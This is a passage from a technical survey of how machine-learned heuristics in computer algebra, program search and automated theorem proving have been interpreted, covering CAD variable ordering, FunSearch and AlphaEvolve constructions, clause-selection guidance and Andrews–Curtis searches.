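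The four models each ranked the features differently, so Pickering and colleagues combined the rankings with the Dowdall system, a voting method that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A feature that one model ranks very low can still do well under this system. SumMaxV won with 3.33 points, which means that three models ranked it first and one ranked it third. Del Río and England had found this feature by studying the bound. AvgAvgV came second with 2.17 points. It averages the degree of the variable over the terms of each polynomial, then averages over the polynomials, and according to Pickering and colleagues no earlier work had considered it relevant. The three features in Brown's rule came eighth, eleventh and last.

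Each of the top six features became its own rule, which is to remove the variable with the lowest value, project, and repeat. For the polynomials x₁x₂x₃ − 1 and x₁² − x₂²x₃, SumMaxV is 1 + 2 = 3 for x₁, 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂ and 1 + 1 = 2 for x₃, so the rule removes x₃ first. Eliminating x₃ between the two polynomials gives x₁³x₂ − x₂², and projection also keeps some of the coefficients. After factoring and dropping repeats, the new set is x₁³ − x₂, x₁ and x₂. SumMaxV is now 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 for x₁ and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 for x₂, so the rule removes x₂ next and x₁ last.

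Finally, they tried all 120 ordered triples of the six features, using later features to break ties in earlier ones. The triple with the lowest total time, T1, uses SumMaxV, then AvgAvgV, then SumSumV, which is the sum of the variable's degrees over all terms. These are the vote's top three features, in the same order. They tested the triples on 1,019 three-variable problems, mostly from real applications, which del Río and England had also used.

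| Rule | Total time (seconds) | Fastest order chosen | Problems finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 7,843 | 55.3% | 968.9 |
| gmods (SumMaxV alone) | 7,192 | 56.3% | 982.6 |
| AvgAvgV alone | 7,139 | 54.4% | 983.5 |
| T1 | 6,896 | 56.7% | 985.7 |
| Perfect chooser | 4,823 | 100% | 1,019 |

The counts of finished problems are fractions because the rules break any remaining ties at random, and the figures are averages over 5,000 runs.

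### Where the improvement comes from

T1 takes 12% less time than Brown's rule and 4% less than gmods, closing about an eighth of the gap between gmods and a perfect chooser. Because T1 starts with SumMaxV, it differs from gmods, the experts' rule, only in how it breaks ties. Gmods has a tie in about a quarter of the problems, but T1 has to choose at random in only 5%.

A small case shows how this can help. In x² + xy² + 1, both variables have degree 2, and gmods has to toss a coin. The average degree over the three terms is 1 for x and 2/3 for y, so T1 removes y. That gives 7 cells, against 17 for removing x. (Brown's rule also removes y, because fewer terms contain it.)

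Even a tie-break that uses no algebra can look good on this benchmark, though. When del Río and England first tested gmods on the same 1,019 problems, they broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered variable, and the total time was 6,945 seconds, within 50 seconds of T1. The later paper switched to random tie-breaking because the benchmark favours certain orders, and a fixed choice can benefit from that. Random tie-breaking makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes gmods a weaker baseline than the original version.

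T1's 296-second advantage over gmods may also depend on very few problems. T1 finishes about three more problems on average, and the total time counts each unfinished problem as twice its 30- or 60-second limit. Those three problems could therefore account for anywhere from a third of the advantage to all of it.

Pickering and colleagues compared the 120 triples on the same benchmark they used to report the result, so the best score will be somewhat inflated. This seems less worrying than it would be for an arbitrary winner, because anyone following the vote would have picked T1 in advance.

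 The bias is therefore probably small, though a fresh set of problems would be the proper test.

It is less clear that the models and SHAP were needed. Eighteen features make 4,896 ordered triples, and a computer could score them all on the training problems without a model or SHAP. SHAP cut the list to 120, and its ranking was informative, since the top three features were also the three best single-feature rules of the six tested. But Pickering and colleagues did not compare SHAP with a direct search. Their results tables also leave out the four models, so they don't show how much of the models' performance T1 retains.

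T1 also isn't a description of what the models do. They choose a whole order from the original polynomials, while T1 chooses one variable at a time and looks at the new polynomials after each projection. And SHAP gives no reason why a feature matters. For SumMaxV the reason is the bound on the number of cells, which came from del Río and England's analysis. Pickering and colleagues offer no such argument for AvgAvgV, so for now it is a useful statistic without a theory. (General doubts about attribution scores come on top of this, as does the alternative of training a small network built from Brown's rule, which people can read directly.)

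### Other problems and more variables

Jing, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested T1 independently in *Breaking the Data Barrier in Learning Symbolic Computation*. The table gives each rule's time as a multiple of the best order's time.

| Problems | Brown | gmods | T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1,019 problems | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Random, three variables | 6.86 | 5.73 | 5.36 |
| Random, four variables | 3.85 | 3.76 | 3.61 |
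| Random, four variables, with more hard cases | 4.50 | 3.68 | 3.87 |

T1 also beats gmods on new three-variable problems and on one of the four-variable sets, but it has no advantage on the original benchmark and does worse than gmods on the harder set. Different handling of ties might explain the result on the original benchmark. Shafiq and colleagues describe T1's performance on independent data as strong, which is fair for the random three-variable problems, but even there T1 takes more than five times as long as the best order.

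Adding more features of the same kind doesn't seem to help much. Jing and colleagues built a rule that uses eleven of the features as successive tie-breakers, in the order given by SHAP, and it scored 5.28 on the random three-variable problems.

They got much better results with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Labelled examples are scarce, because finding the best order means running CAD in every order, and 20,000 examples had taken more than 140 days of processor time. So they first trained the network on related quantities that take little computation. Without this pretraining, its orders took 9.61 times as long as the best ones on the random three-variable problems. The ratio fell to 4.91 when the network had first learned to compute the eleven features of the input polynomials, and to 3.05 when it had learned to compute them for the polynomials that appear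 after one projection. This suggests that the short rules lack information about what projection will do, which the full bound uses and gmods leaves out.

It is uncertain whether the transformer relies on SumMaxV. Jing and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover it from the network's activations, and they show results for two problems. In one, the true values for the three variables were 2, 1 and 2, and the probe on their projection-trained network gave 1.98, 1.86 and 1.86. These estimates are about the right size, but using a rule requires knowing which variable has the lowest value, and the probe's estimates are nearly the same for all three.

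The gap between rules and networks may widen with more variables. England reported that, on earlier sets of application problems, orders chosen by human rules took 27% longer than the best order for problems with three variables and 98% longer for those with four, while orders chosen by learned models took 6% and 67% longer. In a nine-variable example from Jing and colleagues, the solver did not finish within 100 seconds using any order from the written rules, but it finished in 9 to 16 seconds using orders from three of their networks.

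### Choosing how to integrate

Symbolic integration involves a similar choice. Maple has 13 methods for finding a formula for an integral and tries them in a fixed order until one works. Some have a guard, a short piece of code that checks whether the method is worth trying. In *Symbolic Integration Algorithm Selection with Machine Learning* (2024), a network that reads expressions as trees made better choices than Maple's fixed order.

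Barket, England and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, used 1.5 million expressions to train a separate transformer for each integration method to predict whether it would succeed. The transformers did better than all four existing guards, the checks that recommend whether to try a method. For the Trager method, the guard was right 68% of the time and the transformer 98%. The method worked only 16% of the time when the guard recommended it, compared with 92% when the transformer did. But the guards run in about a millionth of a second and the transformers in about a tenth of a second, so a short rule extracted from a transformer would be valuable.

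Barket and colleagues looked for a usable heuristic with layer integrated gradients. This method moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps, 50 in this case, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each symbol along the way. The absolute value counted against the Risch method, which revealed the omission in Maple's checks mentioned earlier. The Risch method is designed for elementary functions, which exclude the absolute value, and nobody has proved that it works when one is present.

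The result suggests an easy check to add to Maple, but the mathematics behind the check was already in a textbook. Barket and colleagues needed experts to recognise that the score was meaningful, and they did not report how much time the check would save by itself.

Few people have followed up on the explanations. Shafiq and colleagues found only two such studies for CAD and this one for integration. Work on the choosers themselves has continued. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* appeared in 2025, and the conference programme *SCML-2026* (Buchberger, Charton and colleagues, 2026) lists a talk by John, Barket and England on replacing the hand-written order of integration rules with learned policies.

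## Is it better to learn heuristics in readable form?

TrueDegree and T1 both came from training an opaque model and then looking for a rule in it, which researchers call post-hoc explainability. Another option is ante-hoc explainability, where the computer can learn only rules of a kind that people can read. This removes the worry about faithfulness, because the rule and its explanation are the same thing. Florescu and England (2024), in *Constrained Neural Networks for Interpretable Heuristic Creation to Optimise Computer Algebra Systems*, point out that some researchers dispute the common assumption that this restriction reduces performance, and that the answer probably varies between applications.

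### Brown's rule as a network

Florescu and England worked on the variable order in CAD, starting from Brown's rule. Call the three numbers it compares for each variable F₁ (highest power), F₂ (highest total degree of a term containing the variable) and F₃ (number of such terms). The rule then fits into a single score,

y = F₁w² + F₂w + F₃,

provided that w is more than 1 above every value that F₁, F₂ and F₃ take. The three numbers then work like the digits of a three-digit number, so a difference in F₁ outweighs anything the other two can add. The variable with the lowest score comes first.

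The first layer of a small neural network computes this score for each variable. The second layer has one output for each of the six possible orders. Each output is the sum of the score of the first variable in that order, twice the score of the second and three times the score of the third. The output is largest for the order that runs from the lowest score to the highest, which is Brown's order.

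Anyone can now change the network's inputs or weights and still have a rule about as short as the original. Florescu and England first tried every ordered triple from 28 features, 19,656 in all, on random problems. This is the kind of direct search that Pickering and colleagues did not compare with SHAP. The fastest triple was:

1. the sum, over the polynomials, of the variable's highest degree in each;
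2. the sum, over the polynomials, of the highest total degree of a term containing the variable;
3. the number of polynomials containing the variable.

The first of these is SumMaxV, which del Río and England derived from a bound and which came first in the SHAP vote, so three quite different methods have led to it. AvgAvgV, which came second in that vote, lacks this support. The method for generating features included averages, but none of the three winning features uses one.

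The polynomials x₁x₂x₃ − 1 and x₁² − x₂²x₃ show how the two triples differ. Under Brown's rule, x₁ and x₂ both have the values 2, 3 and 2, so the choice between them is random. Under the new triple, x₁ has 3, 5 and 2, x₂ has 3, 6 and 2, and x₃ has 2, 6 and 2. With w = 30, the scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2,852, 2,882 and 1,982, which gives the order x₃, x₁, x₂.

On a separate set of real problems, Brown's rule took 10,580 seconds in total and the new triple took 10,181. Florescu and England then trained the weights, starting from w = 30. After three passes through the training data, the total fell to 9,908 seconds, about 6% less than with Brown's rule.

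The second improvement is harder to trust than the first. Ties on all three features were common, and Florescu and England attribute the improvement to the new weights avoiding them. But if two variables have identical features, no formula that treats the variables alike can separate them. The trained weights must therefore treat x₁, x₂ and x₃ differently, which has no algebraic basis. This could still save time, as fixed tie-breaking seems to have done for gmods. Florescu and England also tracked performance on the real problems during training, so the 9,908 seconds were not measured on an untouched test set.

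That leaves a gain of about 4% from a rule that anyone can apply by hand. The comparison doesn't include an unrestricted network, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the restriction reduces performance. Florescu and England say it "remains to be shown" whether outputs like these can lead to new mathematical understanding.

### A priority function for cap sets

Requiring a heuristic to be a computer program is much less restrictive than requiring it to be a formula with three terms. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short Python functions. A language model receives two earlier functions and writes a new one. A fixed program runs the new function, scores the result and adds the function to a pool. Later prompts draw on that pool, favoring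 functions that are short and score high. The results took about a million samples. The language model is not trained on the problem, so all the learning happens in the pool of programs.

The best-known application is to cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n entries, each entry 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero modulo 3, or equivalently no three lie on a line. For n = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Including (2,2) would break it, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to zero modulo 3. Nobody knew the largest possible size of a cap set beyond n = 6.

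People wrote most of the program. It goes through the lists in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't form a line with two already kept. FunSearch supplied only the function that assigns the priorities, and this function is a policy expressed as code. A poor priority function gives a small cap set but never an invalid one. FunSearch matched the best known sizes for n from 3 to 7, and for n = 8 it found a cap set of 512 lists, where the previous record was 496.

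The winning function repeatedly checks whether an entry equals the one in the mirrored position, counting from the other end. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used that clue to write out the set by hand, as four groups of 128 lists. The first group has a simple description, since no entry is 0 and at least two of three mirrored pairs match. The other three groups depend on 32 specific patterns of positions, which the construction simply lists. Some of the set's properties resemble those of the Hill cap, the optimal set for n = 6, but the resemblance doesn't explain the 32 patterns. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim only "a degree of understanding of what this set is", which seems right.

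### A symmetry in the code

Reading the code was more clearly useful on a related problem, finding lower bounds on the capacity C of cap sets. The largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ members when n is large. Mathematicians get lower bounds on C from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into big ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of lists, each with 12 entries, 7 of them non-zero, and this raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

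The function behind it compares each position with the positions four and eight places earlier, so it handles the twelve positions as four triples, such as positions 0, 4 and 8. The researchers noticed this, checked the set, and found that rotating the entries within any one triple left the set unchanged. They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry, where including one list means including all its rotated copies. The smaller search space let them reach lists of 15 and then 24 entries, with bounds of 2.2194 and 2.2202.

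The bound rose by 0.0004 before anyone read the code and by another 0.0018 afterwards. It was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the best cited upper bound, 2.756, is still far away. Among the cases covered so far, this is the best evidence that reading a learned heuristic can produce mathematics, because the symmetry is a fact about the set that anyone can verify without the program.

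It is less clear why the symmetry appeared. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that symmetric solutions are rare, but that FunSearch tends to find them because they take less code and language models write code like people do. The symmetry may therefore reflect the search method as much as the problem. The later bounds show that assuming symmetry is useful, but not that the best admissible sets must be symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also do not explain the penalties of 6.3 and 2.2 or the various powers of 0.98 in the same function.

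### A packing rule that depends on the units

FunSearch also produced rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin immediately. The standard rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least free space that can still hold the item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared the number of bins each rule used with a lower bound on the optimum. On the benchmark with the fewest items, best fit exceeded this bound by 5.81% and the evolved rule by 5.30%. On the benchmark with the most items, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%, even though the rule had evolved only on small problems.

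Several of these rules share a simple idea, which is to put an item in the fullest bin only if it fits tightly, and otherwise to choose a bin where it leaves a bigger gap. Unlike the cap set function, this human-level heuristic comes with a reason, which is that later items are unlikely to fit in small gaps, so that space is wasted.

The code, however, contains more than the idea. One published rule gives each bin the score 1000 − b(b − s), where b is the free space and s is the size of the item. For the fullest bin, it multiplies that score by s and subtracts (b − s)⁴. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. If an item of size 30 arrives and two bins have 50 and 60 units free, the scores are −160,000 and −800, so the item goes into the second bin and leaves room for another of the same size. If everything is measured in units ten times as large, the item is 3 and the spaces are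 5 and 6. The scores become 2,954 and 982, so the item goes into the first bin.

Only the problem's units have changed. The constants in the code determine what counts as a tight fit, and they suit the sizes in its training problems. Someone who remembered only the sentence about tight fits would have to work out that threshold again for any new set of items.

### Programs that search and programs that construct

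AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite whole files of up to hundreds of lines. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 problems, using two modes. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. In generalizer mode, it evolves a program that must build a good object for any size n.

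Georgiev and colleagues say that the search programs are not easy to interpret. For the problem of spreading points over a sphere as far apart as possible, the programs often treated a few small cases separately and then ran an optimisation routine, which could be long and obscure. The final answer also tends to come from a chain of programs, each refining the result of the one before. A patient person could follow every line of the code, but it doesn't reduce to a short rule.

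The objects these programs find can be much clearer than the programs themselves. For the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which concerns the entropy of combinations of two random variables, the best distributions looked like bell curves on a grid. That observation led Tao to prove how one of the constants in the problem behaves. The lower bound came directly from the examples, and Tao guessed the upper bound, then proved it with existing methods.

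A neural network can be just as useful in this way. *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer on the best objects from a simple search, used its output as starting points for more searching, and repeated the process. One test problem was to fit as many edges as possible into a graph with 20 points and no triangles. The simple search reached 99 edges twice in 40,000 attempts and never reached the maximum of 100. Starting from 37,000 graphs the transformer produced, it reached 100 edges 46 times. After five more rounds, nearly all the transformer's graphs had two groups of points, with every point joined to all those in the other group. Anyone can see this pattern by looking at the graphs, without examining how the network works internally.

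The two approaches can also complement each other. On a 64 × 64 grid, PatternBoost had found 110 points with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Georgiev and colleagues studied its sets and advised AlphaEvolve that good ones are nearly symmetric and keep most of their points near the edge. With that advice, AlphaEvolve found 112 points after a few days. People found the useful rule by studying a network's output, and a program that was hard to read then applied it.

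### General programs and their reasons

Generalizer mode comes closer to the aim of readable mathematics. One of its successes concerns Kakeya sets over finite fields. Take all points whose three coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and look for a small set that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction based on squares modulo p, which works whenever p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 and has at most

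p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 13 that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The leading terms were already known, so the improvement is in the smaller ones. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, which explains why the error in the size formula grows like p^(3/2). The program computes the set correctly, but elliptic curves don't appear in it, so a reader could know every line and still not see where that exponent comes from.

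Georgiev and colleagues report that some other general programs worked without anyone identifying the principle behind them. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of an n × n grid. For n = 2025 the answer is 2,112, while an obvious construction needs 4,048. AlphaEvolve found optimal constructions for all perfect squares n, in some cases through programs whose principle nobody identified. One of those programs gave inconsistent results for other values of n, on which it had not been scored.

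A readable program can even suggest something false. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve chose N numbers modulo a prime so that their sums and products took few different values. With primes around a billion, its construction slightly beat the expected growth rate of N to the power 3/2. Deep Think and the human team traced the construction back to a known idea about numbers with only small prime factors. They concluded that the advantage came from N being small and would not matter for large N.

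By 2026, a language model could also produce a general construction without an evolutionary search over programs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) gives the example of Knuth, who used Claude Opus 4.6 to find a formula for splitting a certain network into closed routes that each visit every point once. Finding one had been a longstanding open problem.

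### What readability costs

Two of the AlphaEvolve problems give a rough idea of how much worse results can get when heuristics must be readable. In one, a version of the Kakeya needle problem, the task is to slide n thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve used irregular layouts to beat a classic arrangement by Keich within one or two hours. When Georgiev and colleagues asked for concise, human-readable algorithms instead, the results were worse than Keich's for large n. After people suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, AlphaEvolve produced better programs that built on his idea.

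The second problem is to find a lower bound on a constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality. The constant is known exactly and is about 1.5675. Search mode reached 1.5080. Generalizer mode quickly reached 1.5, slightly below search mode's result, and stopped there. With hints from the literature, it reached about 1.533, above search mode's result.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of readability, because a general program also has to work for every n, which is harder. Some restrictions also help. For example, Georgiev and colleagues got programs that generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small n.

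### Formulas and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Mathematicians are most used to reading formulas. Symbolic regression searches directly for a short formula that fits the data, but short formulas were not enough to imitate the monomial-order agents of Bunch and colleagues.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are a less direct way to get a readable result. In an ordinary network, the connections carry numbers and each unit applies a fixed function. In a KAN, each connection carries its own function of one variable, which training adjusts, and the units only add. The design is based on a theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold that any continuous function of several variables on a box can be written using only functions of one variable and addition. Halverson explains that KANs are attractive for mathematics because a person can plot each learned curve, replace one that looks like a parabola with an actual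 parabola, and often end up with an exact formula.

Multiplication makes a good test, since it appears to need more than addition. But

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²,

so a KAN can multiply using straight lines in its first layer and two parabolas in its second. For positive numbers it is also true that xy = exp(log x + log y), which gives a KAN with two logarithm curves followed by an exponential. A network trained only on positive numbers could settle on either. Both formulas are short and exact, but someone reading the first might look for a role for squares in the problem, and someone reading the second might look for logarithms. The data can't decide between them until x or y reaches zero, where the logarithm no longer exists.

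## What have networks that guide proof search revealed?

When a heuristic's input is only six exponents or three degrees, it is reasonable to hope that a short formula can describe it. Networks that guide proof searches take whole logical statements of any length as input, so it is harder to say what a readable version of their heuristics would look like. Researchers have studied these networks in automatic provers, proof assistants and rewriting problems, where the searches differ mainly in the options the network chooses from.

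### Clauses, tactics and moves

An automatic prover such as E works by contradiction. To prove that 4 is even from "0 is even" and "if n is even, so is n + 2", it adds "4 is not even" and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. One useful consequence is "2 is even". But the prover can also combine the rule with itself to get "if n is even, so is n + 4", then n + 6, n + 8 and so on without end. Most of these clauses are useless here, so the prover's success depends heavily on which clause it picks next.

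The best hand-written heuristics in the theorem prover E alternate between criteria, for example taking the oldest clause and then the shortest. Loos and colleagues added a network trained on traces of earlier proofs to this rotation. Because the network was slow, they used it only for the first part of each search and used the faster hand-written rules for the rest. Together, several such strategies proved 7.36% of the theorems that no automatic prover had previously proved in the Mizar library, a large collection of formal mathematics.

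In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof usually works backwards from the goal, and each tactic replaces the goal with simpler ones. A tactic can take arguments, such as the name of a lemma or an expression to substitute, so there are often infinitely many valid next steps (Poesia and Goodman, 2022, *Peano*). The network can't score all of them, so it generates some candidate tactics and ranks those, as AlphaProof's network does.

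A rewriting problem like the Andrews–Curtis game has a finite number of possible moves at each step. In the version that Fagan and colleagues use, a move splices one word into the other at a chosen point in each. Two words of seven letters allow 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 moves (the 4 counts the choices of which word to replace and whether to invert the other), and the program blocks those in which no letters cancel.

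### Which features of a clause matter?

ENIGMA is a family of learned guides for the theorem prover E. *ENIGMA-NG* (2019) lists its hand-designed features, including chains of three nested symbols, counts of each symbol, and the numbers of positive and negative parts in a clause. For the clause P(f(a, b)), the chains are P–f–a and P–f–b. These features depend on names, so a preference about f doesn't help with a problem that has the same structure but where the function is called g. A later version leaves the names out, and *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021) reports that it gave the best results up to then. Evidently, good guidance can be based on how symbols fit together without using their names.

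The network in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (Suda, 2021) used even less information. It evaluated a clause by how the prover had derived it and which built-in axioms the derivation used. It still improved the performance of Vampire, another leading prover, by 41% on a set of problems from the SMT-LIB collection.

A newer network for Vampire also receives 12 simple facts about each clause, including its age, its number of symbols and whether it descends from the statement to be proved (*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, 2025). Age and size are the quantities that hand-written rules use. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) reports that the simple facts make only a small difference to the results. Age and size could still matter, because the network also processes the clause's derivation step by step and its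 terms symbol by symbol, so it could work out both quantities for itself. Duplicated inputs caused the same problem for the SHAP scores.

Testing networks on collections of problems they weren't trained on gave a better clue. Chvalovský and colleagues trained a separate network on each of four collections. With about 12 seconds per problem, guidance raised the number of unseen Mizar problems that Vampire solved from 1,543 to 3,101 out of 5,000. The number rose from 2,178 to 2,715 for problems from the proof assistant Isabelle, and from 399 to 772 for problems from Coq. But each fully trained network did worse than Vampire's ordinary rules on the other collections. A network trained on a general library called TPTP seemed to be an exception because it did well on Mizar problems. Its advantage disappeared when they retrained it without the TPTP problems that had come from Mizar.

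Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to compensate for quirks of the encoding. The Mizar and Isabelle translations, for instance, mark an object's type quite differently. The researchers also compared how different networks scored the clauses in individual problems, and found no single dominant explanation. If their suspicion is right, a faithful account of one of these networks would largely be about how the problems are encoded.

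A network trained on all four collections was almost as good on each as the specialised networks. It might have learned something general about proofs, or only the quirks of each collection. Testing it on a fifth collection would help show which.

Another experiment by Chvalovský and colleagues is more promising for mathematics. Modern provers use an ordering of terms to rule out many inferences that theory shows to be unnecessary. The experiment switched Vampire to an older set of rules without this restriction, which adds many extra clauses to the search. With a trained network guiding it, this version solved more problems than ordinary Vampire did without guidance. The network must have made up for the missing theory, but we can't tell how from the number of problems solved.

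Another possibility is that guidance mostly finds proofs that a different hand-written strategy would have found. Provers normally run many strategies in turn. When Chvalovský and colleagues added guided strategies to such a mix, it solved 4.1% more problems overall and 12.2% more within ten seconds. Both gains are much smaller than those from guiding a single strategy.

### Ranking and confidence

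A network can rank the options well and still guide a search badly. Zombori, Urban and Olšák (2021), in *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover*, found this with plCoP, a prover that builds a proof as a tree and has a limited number of possible inferences at each point. Its search repeatedly visits the branch with the highest value of

rᵢ / nᵢ + c · pᵢ · √(ln N / nᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the total reward from branch i so far, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the position above, pᵢ is the policy's probability and c is a constant.

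If two branches have the same average reward, the search keeps their second terms roughly equal, so the number of visits is proportional to pᵢ². If the policy gives the branches probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 200 visits split into about 138 and 62. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the split is about 198 and 2. The ranking is the same in both cases, but with the overconfident policy the search hardly explores the second branch. In most of these experiments, plCoP committed to one branch after 200 visits and never went back, so choosing the wrong branch could prevent it from finding a proof.

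Of 2,003 Mizar problems, a graph neural network solved 1,050, while boosted decision trees, a simpler method, solved 1,171. The trees' probabilities were more spread out. Zombori and colleagues then retrained the network with a bonus for entropy, which rewarded it for spreading its probabilities, and it solved 1,228. Too large a bonus reduced the total to 1,086. Flattening all the probabilities by the same formula helped much less, with at most 1,079 solved.

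They also tried keeping little of the network's output except the order. The prover replaced each of the network's lists of probabilities with a fixed random list with a set entropy, arranged in the network's order. This solved 1,154 problems. The prover had solved 523 before any training, so the order and one general level of confidence account for about 90% of the best network's improvement.

This should make a rule easier to extract, because the rule would only have to sort the inferences. But there may be no single order to find. On positions from unfamiliar problems, the trees and the networks agreed on the best inference only about 58% of the time, and on the whole order about 22% of the time. The trees also solved more of those problems, 491 against 399 for the best network. Explaining how one of these heuristics sorts the inferences might explain very little about the other.

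### Satisfiability

Satisfiability problems are a simpler setting for looking inside a network. The task is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b", is true. In 2018, Selsam and colleagues trained a network called NeuroSAT to answer yes or no. It keeps a list of numbers for each variable and for its negation, and updates them by passing messages to and from the clauses. On satisfiable problems, these lists often fell into two groups, and reading one group as true and the other as false gave a correct solution. This worked for about 70% of the satisfiable problems in their main test, although the training data contained no solutions.

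Anyone can check such a solution by substituting it into the clauses. The solution shows that the network found more than its yes or no answer, but not how it did so.

Palumbo and colleagues worked out how a small transformer solves 2-SAT, in which every clause has two parts. The first layer splits the formula into clauses, and the second tests them by brute force against the possible assignments, whose number doubles with each extra variable. The textbook method scales far better. It reads "a or b" as "if not a, then b" and "if not b, then a", then looks for a chain of implications from a variable to its opposite and back, which would make the formula unsatisfiable. The network was trained only on formulas with few variables, where brute force works well enough. So even a detailed account of how a network solves a problem can give mathematicians a worse algorithm than the one they already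 had.

### Networks that predict Lean tactics

There seems to be very little research on interpreting networks that choose tactics in Lean, even though those choices are the closest to a mathematician's. *Activation Steering in Neural Theorem Provers* (2025) reports that language models often suggest the right tactic but rank it too low, and that adding a vector to their internal activations can improve the suggestions. This is evidence that changing a model's activations can influence its ranking, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing tactics that a person could follow.

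These networks are difficult to interpret partly because they are usually large language models, which output text instead of a score for each item on a list. Tactics also range from applying a single named lemma to running an automatic simplifier, and a network's tendency to choose the simplifier reveals little about what mathematics it has learned. Even so, researchers could easily ask some basic questions, such as whether a simple probe can recover the number of remaining steps from the activations of a network that was never trained to estimate it.

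### What came out of the Andrews–Curtis searches

Learned heuristics for the Andrews–Curtis game predate the recent reinforcement learning work. Krawiec and Swan (2016), in *Distance Metric Ensemble Learning and the Andrews-Curtis Conjecture*, combined several learned measures of distance from the goal and solved 19 presentations that had been potential counterexamples for years.

Shehper and colleagues got their more general results from greedy search with a one-line heuristic written by people. They tested presentations with the relations x⁻¹yⁿx = yⁿ⁺¹ and x = w, where the word w contains x and x⁻¹ equally often. Greedy search solved every one they tested with n = 1, which encouraged them to look for a proof that all such presentations are solvable.

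The proof is short. For n = 1, the first relation is the same as yx = xy², so an x can move left past a y if the y becomes y². Similar replacements move x to the left past y⁻¹, and x⁻¹ to the right past either. For example, if the second relation is x = yxyx⁻¹, replacing yx gives

x = xy²yx⁻¹ = xy³x⁻¹,

which simplifies to x = y³. Substituting this into x⁻¹yx = y² gives y = y². So y = 1, and therefore x = 1. Every step is a combination of permitted moves, and the same procedure works for any w.

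Another result came from the moves made by a greedy search. Starting from AK(5), which has 17 letters, the search found an equivalent presentation with 16 after visiting 20 million positions. Shehper and colleagues generalised these moves to prove that every AK(n) is equivalent to a presentation with n + 11 letters. The original has 2n + 7, so for n = 10 the length falls from 27 to 21. For AK(3), the smallest unsolved case, the new presentation is one letter longer than the original.

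The trained agent contributed two solutions, of 205 and 1,085 moves. Shehper and colleagues removed sequences of moves that had no effect, leaving 195 and 381. Before reaching the goal, the presentations grew from 17 letters to 29 in one solution and from 19 to 30 in the other. These solutions settle two cases, but the general theorems don't depend on them.

In 2024, Shehper and colleagues announced that AK(3), one of the Akbulut–Kirby presentations, was solvable in a version of the game that allows extra moves. Their agent had correctly connected AK(3) to a presentation that a 2002 paper described as solvable in that version. But the 2002 paper contained a misprint that had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years, and correcting it left the claim without support. The 2025 version of Shehper and colleagues' paper explains the problem and no longer makes the claim. Replaying the agent's moves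 could not have caught the error, because it came from the 2002 paper.

The 2026 study by Fagan and colleagues shows a similar division of labour. Their splicing moves let greedy search solve over 100 presentations that earlier searches had not. Fagan and colleagues also sorted the 550 unsolved presentations into 261 groups, so that solving any member of a group would solve the rest. The agent solved at most 610 presentations, all of which greedy search also solved.

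The agent's advantage was its shorter paths. Among presentations where both methods needed at least 50 steps, greedy search found the shorter path only twice. Fagan and colleagues credit the agent's value function, which allows detours through longer words. One could begin to characterize these detours by collecting the positions where the agent lengthens a word and looking for something they share. However, the agent was trained on these same presentations, so some of its short paths may come from repeated training on particular problems rather than from a general rule.

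Carreras (2026) has since explained part of what makes some presentations hard, in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier*. Shehper and colleagues had stated that four presentations with 14 letters were equivalent to AK(3), but had not published the moves. Carreras gives sequences of moves for two of them, which a small program can check in under a second. No sequence has been published for the other two.

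Carreras also measured how long the presentations must become on the way to AK(3) when every move is a splice with some cancellation. One of the two solved cases can get there without exceeding 19 letters, while the two unsolved cases would need at least 27. The lengths of the words may explain the difference. Splicing adds the lengths of the two words and removes two letters for each cancelling pair. The solved cases have words of nine and five letters, and a splice with two cancelling pairs turns the longer word into one of 9 + 5 − 4 = 10 letters, so the total rises only from 14 to 15. The unsolved cases have two words of seven letters, and every first splice produces a word of 10 or 12 letters, which raises the total from 14 to 17 or 19.

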